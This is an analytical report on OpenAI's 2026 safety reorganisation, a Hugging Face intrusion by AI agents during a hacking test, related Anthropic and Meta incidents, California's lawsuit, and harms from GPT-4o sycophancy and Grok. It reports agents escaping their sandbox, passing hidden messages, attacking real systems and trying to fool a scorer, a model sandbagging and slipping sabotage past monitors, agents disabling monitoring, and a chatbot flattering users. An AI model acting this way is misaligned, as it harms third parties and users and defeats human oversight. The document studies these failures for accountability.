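OpenAI has kept the same Preparedness Framework since April 2025, but it has repeatedly moved the staff who carry it out. By late March 2026, Sam Altman had reportedly put Mark Chen, the chief research officer, in charge of the safety teams. In July, Chen merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, a vice-president who reports to him. He argued that safety staff needed to influence models earlier in their development. Critics responded that safety staff who report to the head of research are less able to hold research back.

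### Team closures from 2024 to early 2026

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to build AI that is smarter than people but still safe. It promised the team 20% of its computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). The team never received that share, according to reporting cited by Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry.

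Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the team. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had played a key part in the board's brief removal of CEO Sam Altman in November 2023. His departure became public on 14 May 2024 (Metz, 2024). Leike left the same month, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". By 28 May, OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups (Fortune, 2024).

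That August, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities, had left. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks. In October, OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage wrote that no frontier developer was ready for AGI, and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

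According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Altman announced the team on 25 September 2024, and its job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Data Phoenix adds that the team also checked whether the company's internal operations were consistent with that mission. Superalignment had a different job, though press accounts often describe the Mission Alignment team as its successor. The Mission Alignment team's closure therefore reveals little about OpenAI's technical safety research.

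The date OpenAI closed its mission alignment team is also uncertain. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) appeared on 11 February, but Platformer had reported that OpenAI broke up the team "in recent weeks", so the closure may have happened in January. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation and said the team's seven members were doing similar work elsewhere. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist".

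Earlier, in August 2025, Chen had moved the Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers who shape how models treat users, into the larger group that refines models after their initial training, TechCrunch reported.

### From Altman to Chen to Glaese

Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on fundraising, supply chains and data centres, according to SiliconSnark's *Sam Altman Delegated AI Safety to Go Build Datacenters* (26 March 2026). Chen took over safety, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over security. Chen is the chief research officer, so he leads the people building models. SiliconSnark mistakenly calls him the "Chief Risk Officer", a role that would make him a check on them.

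In March Brockman reported to Altman and spent most of his time writing code, according to an organisation chart from The Information. By July he was running OpenAI's product teams and had taken charge of how the company sells its products. If security still reports to him, he oversees both the staff who protect models from theft and the people who sell them.

On Friday 10 July, Wired reporter Zeff revealed the merger of OpenAI's safety teams into its research division. Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain, his interim replacement, reports to Glaese.

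News of two departures in the same week led to some confusion over dates. Achiam told colleagues on Tuesday 7 July that he would leave later that month, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). On 9 July, Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that a top safety and policy executive would leave on 24 July. The "safety chief" in that title is probably Achiam, because the report appeared a day before the news about Heidecke. The newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, gives the end of July as Heidecke's departure date.

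At the end of July, OpenAI divided preparedness work among subject leads, all of them under Jain, whom the company called "our head of safety" in a statement to TNW. OpenAI had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams already shared the preparedness work, so the division was not entirely new.

Other senior staff left over the summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. It also cites a Wired report of a "messy reorganization" among the teams that align OpenAI's most powerful models. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November announce no new reporting line.

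### Who could object to a launch

The table shows how objections would travel through management, assuming that Chen reports to Altman.

| Period | Management line | How a safety leader could object to a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Until May 2024 | Sutskever co-led Superalignment while serving as chief scientist | Sutskever could object as a senior executive |
| Late 2024 to March 2026 | Heidecke's teams, under Altman's direct oversight | Heidecke could go to Altman |
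| March to July 2026 | Heidecke, Chen, Altman | Heidecke would go to Chen first |
| Since July 2026 | Subject leads, Jain, Glaese, Chen, Altman | Jain would go to Glaese, and then to Chen |

In early 2026, there were no known managers between the head of safety systems and the chief executive, whereas Jain reports to the chief executive through two managers, both responsible for research.

The transfer left the formal power to stop a release with the chief executive, subject to the board's committee. Staff can also ask the Safety Advisory Group for an urgent review without going through their managers.

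But the chief executive can designate someone else to decide. If Altman gave Chen that job along with the safety teams, Chen would be approving models from the research division he heads. No published account indicates that Altman did this, but OpenAI could settle the question by naming the person who decides.

### Departing staff and the company's replies

David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and criticized the company in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson blamed the company's culture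 rather than a missing rule, so his essay supports concern about OpenAI's speed more than it supports any particular reporting line for safety teams.

Leike repeated his complaint about products to the Financial Times in August, but he had left two years earlier, so he did not see the merger from inside. A former senior employee told Obsolete in 2025 that Aleksander Madry, whom OpenAI had moved out of preparedness the previous summer, had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This suggests that safety leaders had lost influence long before they reported to Chen.

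The July 2026 departures provide less support for OpenAI's critics. Aidatumpoint claims that departing safety leaders all cite a mismatch between OpenAI's structure and its mission, yet Achiam gave no single reason for leaving. Zeff reports that Heidecke left after the reorganisation, but does not say that he left in protest. Gizmodo considers the possibility that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to ship products faster, but concedes that there is no direct evidence for it. One of Axios' anonymous sources offers an explanation that suits the company, describing the wider wave of executive exits as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

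OpenAI released GPT-5.6 earlier in the week of the merger and said that the model showed more worrying misaligned behaviour than previous models. OpenAI had probably planned the reorganisation before the launch, since the two were only days apart, although Aidatumpoint presents the reorganisation as the company's response.

The merger's only known effects are therefore changes to job titles and managers. It may have made safety staff less vocal or quicker to spot problems, but nobody has identified a launch that went differently because of it.

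### Chen's case for the merger

Chen set out his reasons in a memo to staff and a statement to Wired. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. OpenAI is training models much faster than before.
2. The time between releases has fallen as a result.
3. Safety work therefore needs more coordination than it used to.
4. Safety staff need an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches.
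5. Safety and research should therefore share a leader.

The first two steps are well supported. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions weren't "very fair", but OpenAI itself cited more frequent releases as one reason for revising its framework that month.

Evidence from former staff makes the third step plausible too. One told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was never clear what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. Shared management could help with this, although a secretive company can keep people apart even when they have the same boss.

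The fourth step holds for problems that begin in training. Suppose a coding model earns rewards for passing tests and learns to fake the results. A researcher who notices this in the first week can change the reward. If a reviewer finds it just before launch, they can ask for monitoring or a delay, but repairing the model may mean repeating much of the training.

The fifth step doesn't follow from the others, because safety staff could help plan a training run, see its data and attend every launch meeting while reporting to someone outside research. Company lawyers often work with product teams this way. Chen could answer that a common manager settles disputes faster and can move people between projects, which matters when releases are close together. That is a real advantage, but he already managed both groups before July, so any gain from the transfer had to come from Glaese's attention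 to daily decisions.

OpenAI sets its own release schedule, so Chen's premises also support a different conclusion, that the company could release models less often if safety staff can't keep up. Aidatumpoint similarly objects that Chen treats speed as the cause of the problem but not as something safety staff might reduce.

### The objection from independence

A head of research succeeds by producing better models. Safety researchers have a reason to soften their objections if the same person controls their promotions, staff and computing power. Managers may also settle a concern, perhaps in good faith, before it reaches the chief executive. Superalignment's missing computing power shows that a safety team can depend on resources it doesn't control, whatever its formal standing.

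The objection has limits. Altman also wants successful launches, so the safety teams were not independent when they reported to him. The head of safety systems had no formal veto before the merger. Glaese's background in alignment should make her harder to mislead about a model's faults than a purely commercial executive. The loss of access to Altman is more definite. Heidecke could argue his case directly to Altman, who made the release decision, while Jain may have to persuade two people who would also be set back by a delay.

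In August, about a month after the merger, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model over the model's cyber abilities. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that restraint is impossible when safety staff work under a research executive. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face and the company was under intense scrutiny, so the delay is weaker evidence than one that outsiders had no reason to demand. TNW also notes that OpenAI did not reveal who made the decision.

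### Combining early involvement with independent review

In the earlier example of a model that might help a novice make a pathogen, integrated staff could remove hazardous papers before training. A late reviewer could ask for better filters or limits on access, but could not easily remove the knowledge from the finished model. Early involvement also matters for models that never reach the public. The models in the Hugging Face incident were operating "under reduced safeguards" during an internal evaluation, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A reviewer who started work only after a launch request would have been involved too late.

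An independent reviewer is most useful when the integrated staff want to proceed. They may have spent months on the pathogen model's safeguards and come to trust them. If the filters stop 90% of attacks and the company had required 95%, the staff may be tempted to accept the result because the launch date is near. A reviewer who had no part in that work could reject the lower figure or refuse to call a test adequate. But that refusal has little effect unless the reviewer has authority to delay the launch or reports directly to someone who does.

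A company can have both by giving the jobs to different people. Safety researchers would work within the training teams. A smaller group outside research would review their evidence and have its own computing power and access to unreleased models. This resembles the first and second lines of defence. Under the European Code's suggested arrangement, neither Chen nor Glaese could be the executive who monitors risk.

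Using separate groups to design and judge safeguards would cost more, the groups would sometimes disagree, and the outside reviewers might fall behind on technical details. Robinson would probably accept these drawbacks. He wants AI developers to copy nuclear plants and busy airports, where redundant systems keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. If the same people design and judge a safeguard, one mistaken belief can lead them to build it badly and then approve it.

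OpenAI already has some independent review. When the board's Safety and Security Committee started in May 2024, its members included Altman and five senior employees. Altman had left by that September, when Zico Kolter became chair. The committee has therefore become more independent of management, even as the safety teams have moved closer to research. But its part-time members would struggle to check a fast series of training runs themselves.

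The embedded assessments that began in November may give safety staff another way to raise concerns. The terms OpenAI published cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and dispute resolution, so a safety researcher who disagreed with Glaese might be able to take the problem to an assessor who does not work for her.

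## The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's training pause

In July 2026, the month OpenAI merged its safety teams into its research division, AI agents the company was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being told to. They were taking a test of hacking ability, so the harm came from preparedness work. In August, OpenAI found that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Both events led OpenAI to slow its training, but they tested different parts of its safety arrangements.

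### How a test became an attack

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. As in its other capability tests, OpenAI reduced the models' refusals, and it left its usual filters off. Two models took part in the break-in: GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already available to customers, and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model did most of the damage. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

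Persistence became a problem because some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these looked for other ways to pass. They found flaws in a shared internal service, which they used to leave each other messages and reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. But the check they were trying to beat wasn't in OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

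Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents also accessed five customer datasets.

### Three warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had at least three chances to recognise the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

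The third warning came on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the internal service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaws. The next day, they notified the software's maker. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had internet access again a day later.

The repairs were a reasonable response to the compromised server, but they addressed only part of the problem, because the same kind of agents went back into the same kind of test. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen it in May and responders had described it in June.

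If a bow-tie diagram of the incident treats the agents' escape from isolation as the top event, that event happened by 26 May. OpenAI then had more than six weeks to respond before the main attack, and it has since conceded that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

### Who detected the attack and who stopped the work

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer concerned about its own data.

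On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its own research systems, which agents had also attacked. Nothing yet linked this activity to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had found some of the same evidence. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that the incidents were probably connected, and told the public on 21 July.

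These dates help clarify a dispute over who discovered what. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. The California Attorney General's complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's later timeline suggests that its team detected an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems but needed Hugging Face's help to recognise the one into Hugging Face's. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. If the agents had not also broken into OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken even longer to recognise that attack.

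Once OpenAI understood what had happened, responders quickly began stopping the active tests. On 20 July the company blocked ExploitGym altogether and cut research systems' access to the internet. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, though on 29 July it found one more copy running. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

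Response teams reported to executive leadership. The investigation and repairs went through the company's safety governance, including the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI briefed the board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. But OpenAI's accounts don't identify who ordered the shutdown or who allowed the tests to resume on 7 July, so they can't show whether moving the safety teams into research sped up or slowed the response. The move can't explain the first two warnings, which came before it, although the head of research already oversaw the safety teams by then.

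### The protections that did not cover the tests

OpenAI had several protections that could have helped, but most of them did not apply to these tests.

| Protection | Status during the tests | Could OpenAI have used it and still measured hacking ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous hacking requests | Off, on purpose | No, because they would have blocked the test itself |
| Instructions to stay within bounds, and automatic review of risky actions | Not applied | Probably, if they restricted only actions outside the task |
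| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Not running on these tests | Yes |
| Isolation from the internet | In place, but the agents found unknown flaws | Yes |

The lack of monitoring is the most important omission, because monitoring would not have changed the test result. OpenAI already monitored many of its large training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents. It says it focused on these because it considered them the highest-risk workloads, combining advanced abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. Monitoring is expensive, so OpenAI had to set priorities. But hacking was an obvious risk in a test that asked a model to hack with its refusals reduced. Giving that test lower priority made sense only if the sandbox held, so OpenAI was in effect relying on the sandbox when it decided where to monitor.

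OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible but somewhat generous, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert helps only if someone acts on it, and the alert of 27 June did not stop the run.

The Preparedness Framework did not clearly close this gap. It required safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a few employees used the research model, but the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. It is unclear whether "large-scale" refers to the number of employees or the number of agents.

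Training the models to behave well was the other form of prevention, and it worked unevenly. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, while others recognised that it was outside their task but joined anyway, in one instance after a different agent told them to go ahead. When OpenAI later simulated the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack forbidden systems in 56% of tests. In a separate experiment, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced such behaviour more than a hundredfold. The instructions had been left out, though they would have been easy to include.

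### The limits of METR's investigation

METR's report is the best independent evidence of what the agents did. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment, but they accepted computing credits and used roughly $400,000 worth. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators said that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

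METR did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or whether its planned repairs were adequate. It also did not cover the earlier escapes during training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR can therefore support the account of the agents' motives, but not OpenAI's account of who saw the warnings and why the tests continued. On those questions, the public has OpenAI's account and the allegations of a state that is suing the company.

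METR's investigators wrote that they had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have to weigh that risk. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

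### The training pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, the company also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened isolation and extended monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

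According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but part of bringing safety up to the level of its models. The break-in clearly influenced the timing, though, and OpenAI later said the two-week pause followed the incident and was meant to let it harden its training systems.

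During the pause, smaller training runs and tests continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. On 18 August, many tasks involving Astra were still waiting. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. As of 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI said that the work caused significant cost and delay, which is some evidence that a frontier developer will give up speed for safety without a regulator ordering it to. But OpenAI chose the conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them. The outside organisations that now assess its safeguards from inside the company only began in November.

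### New duties for monitoring and stopping work

Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it covers every use that involves tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read its reasoning and actions.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, which then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the work. Together, these limits allow about an hour between detection and a pause. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face roughly three days after regaining internet access, so a one-hour response would have been fast enough.

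In June, the on-call staff could let a test continue without first showing that it was safe. Under the new rule, a test should be paused when staff are unsure whether it is safe, so three teams can share responsibility without one having to win an argument for pausing. The rule still relies on people following it, and in the 20 September incident, work continued for two and a half hours. OpenAI was also developing a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answered a page.

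The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches, though this varies widely. The extra computing may explain why OpenAI had not monitored everything before, and it gives the company a continuing reason to narrow the coverage once attention has moved elsewhere.

OpenAI also promised that its AI Safety Incident Response Plan would explicitly cover misaligned models, set triggers for escalating a concern and list the teams that must take part. The plan is also meant to specify who can pause the work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. Those decisions went wrong between May and July, and the company's published outline of the plan had left them unassigned.

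### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents from a related research model gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but that model's final training differed from Astra's.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, based on several days of tests and expert assessments. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks on them. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

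| What the Preparedness Framework required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Announced stricter controls on 7 August and paused the Astra work that did not yet meet them |
| Apply sufficient safeguards during development | Isolated the work, encrypted copies of the model, monitored Astra agents and required an alignment check before internal use |
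| Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently before release | Declared on 1 September that the safeguards did so |

Whether OpenAI fully followed the rule on halting is open to interpretation. If the controls announced on 7 August count as the missing safeguards, the halt could end for each piece of work once it met them. A stricter reading would require all development to stop until OpenAI had written a standard for Critical models and someone had reviewed it. OpenAI says it "delayed parts of" Astra's development and release.

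Before releasing Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. At launch, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced abilities. On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulated ExploitGym tasks, it never tried to attack forbidden systems.

But Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors. OpenAI says these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. They still matter because the company had just made monitoring one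 of its main responses to the break-in. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), so that monitoring was not an independent barrier against them.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, and announced a week later that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. One model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real computers downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

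A contractor, Irregular, had helped run these tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models were supposed to break into a practice target but attacked real ones. According to maxrave.dev's *Anthropic says Claude reached real systems during three cybersecurity evaluation incidents*, Anthropic then stopped all its cyber tests and, on 27 July, notified Irregular and the affected organisations.

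Anthropic had reviewed about 141,000 test runs, but it missed one batch. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a wider search found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system. So for months Anthropic had the records it needed to detect the incident, but no one had found it.

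Meta disclosed its own incident in early August. It said that a mistake by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular denied the model had escaped from a sandbox and called the incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular told Meta about the incident, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*.

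| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the models reached the internet | They found flaws in an internal service | A misunderstanding with Irregular left the tests online | By Meta's account, Irregular set up the test wrongly |
| Who first noticed the harm | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review, by its own account | Irregular, by Meta's account |
| Main targets | Hugging Face | Three organisations, with a fourth case found later | One unnamed organisation |

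The Anthropic and Meta incidents took less skill from the models than the OpenAI incident did, and they were easier to prevent, because someone had to check whether the test environment was connected to the internet. When a contractor runs the environment and the developer supplies a model with weaker safeguards, each may assume that the other has checked. An outside tester can make an assessment more independent, but the developer is still responsible for its model. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta authorises weaker safeguards for testing in a letter to its chief executive. Meta's published framework gives its Chief AI Officer oversight of all testing, which at least indicates who should answer.

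Anthropic disagreed with OpenAI about whether training had to pause. In August it said that its guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The incidents make that confidence look premature, but they don't prove it wrong, because Anthropic's models had not broken out of a sandbox as OpenAI's had.

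### California's lawsuit

In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the break-in, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His complaint argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, despite knowing the models were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation.

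OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. The company also said it had published a technical report and an independent report, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support the claim that the problem is widespread, but they don't rebut the charge that OpenAI missed its own warnings. Most of the steps OpenAI lists came after the attack.

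The evidence on foreseeability is mixed but favours the state. OpenAI could not have known about the particular software flaws, which were previously undiscovered, but it knew that its agents had already escaped their isolation, and it had seen them take over an internal service days before the attack. The court is likely to ask how much of that knowledge reached people with the authority to stop the tests, and whether the company should have made sure that it did.

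The size of the wider problem is also in dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. These totals are a poor basis for judging whether OpenAI is more dangerous than its rivals, because the cases may vary greatly in severity, there is no common definition of losing control, and a company that searches harder will find more incidents.

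Bonta is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties could reach $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could also count violations differently. An order to change how the company tests its models would matter far more. The suit names both the business and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it, so the state is also seeking to hold responsible the organization whose board committee oversees safety.

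## Three product harms: GPT-4o, Grok and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack, a danger that most safety frameworks cover. Three other cases fell largely outside those frameworks. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. In late 2025 and early 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok turned photos of real people into sexualised images. In February 2026, a person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months after OpenAI had banned their ChatGPT account.

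### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

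OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score their answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

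Before the launch, the model generally did well in automated tests of its abilities and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other users'. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some staff who spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

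OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few testers' unease against good metrics. It launched the update because users had reacted well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI already had a rule against this behaviour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec has a section on avoiding sycophancy. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and promised to deal with it partly through its rules on model behaviour. Such rules achieve little if nobody tests whether a model follows them.

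OpenAI responded quickly, fully restoring the previous version about four days after the new one's full release. It monitored the new version over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as "blocking concerns" that could stop a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. The company also added tests for sycophancy and planned to try some updates on volunteers first.

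A tester's hunch is weak evidence, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many earlier updates felt slightly off to testers but turned out to be harmless. Giving every tester a veto would probably cause many pointless delays. A trial with volunteers is a better way to respond to a vague doubt, because it takes little time and produces more evidence.

The new policy leaves much to OpenAI's discretion, since it doesn't specify who can block a launch over behaviour or how serious the problem must be. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it disclosed that the model showed more worrying misaligned behaviour than earlier models. The release didn't necessarily break the policy, because OpenAI may have considered blocking it and decided against doing so. But outsiders can't tell whether the policy affected the decision.

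### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, Grok published antisemitic posts on X, including praise for Adolf Hitler. xAI deleted posts and apologised on 12 July. It said a change to the code and instructions around the chatbot, active for about 16 hours, had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users. One of the instructions was not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI removed the faulty code.

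xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault. This matters because safety frameworks mostly require tests when a company trains or releases a model, so a change to the model's instructions can reach the public without a new assessment. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4o two months earlier, when it wrote that there was no such thing as a "small" launch.

### Sexualised images of real people

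Around the end of 2025, X users found that they could ask Grok to undress people in ordinary photos, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites research that found at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

Both xAI, which built the image tool, and X, which offered it to a very large audience, could have prevented this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and X had submitted three annual reports. X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of them, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

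Vergnolle concludes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The tiny team and the missing risk assessments are good evidence that safety was a low priority, but they don't show that anyone deliberately removed a safeguard. Some other accusations she mentions, such as that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material, come from lawsuits.

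At the start of January, X announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The users who asked for sexual deepfakes are to blame, but punishing them one at a time is slow, and xAI could have made Grok refuse all such requests at once.

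Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January. Two days later, *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still producing sexualised images of celebrities and minors. On 9 January X restricted Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers, who could still make the same kinds of images. By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had stopped people from using the Grok account to create intimate images (Ofcom, 2026).

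These limits do not seem to have solved the problem. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform in June.

### Investigations without a decision

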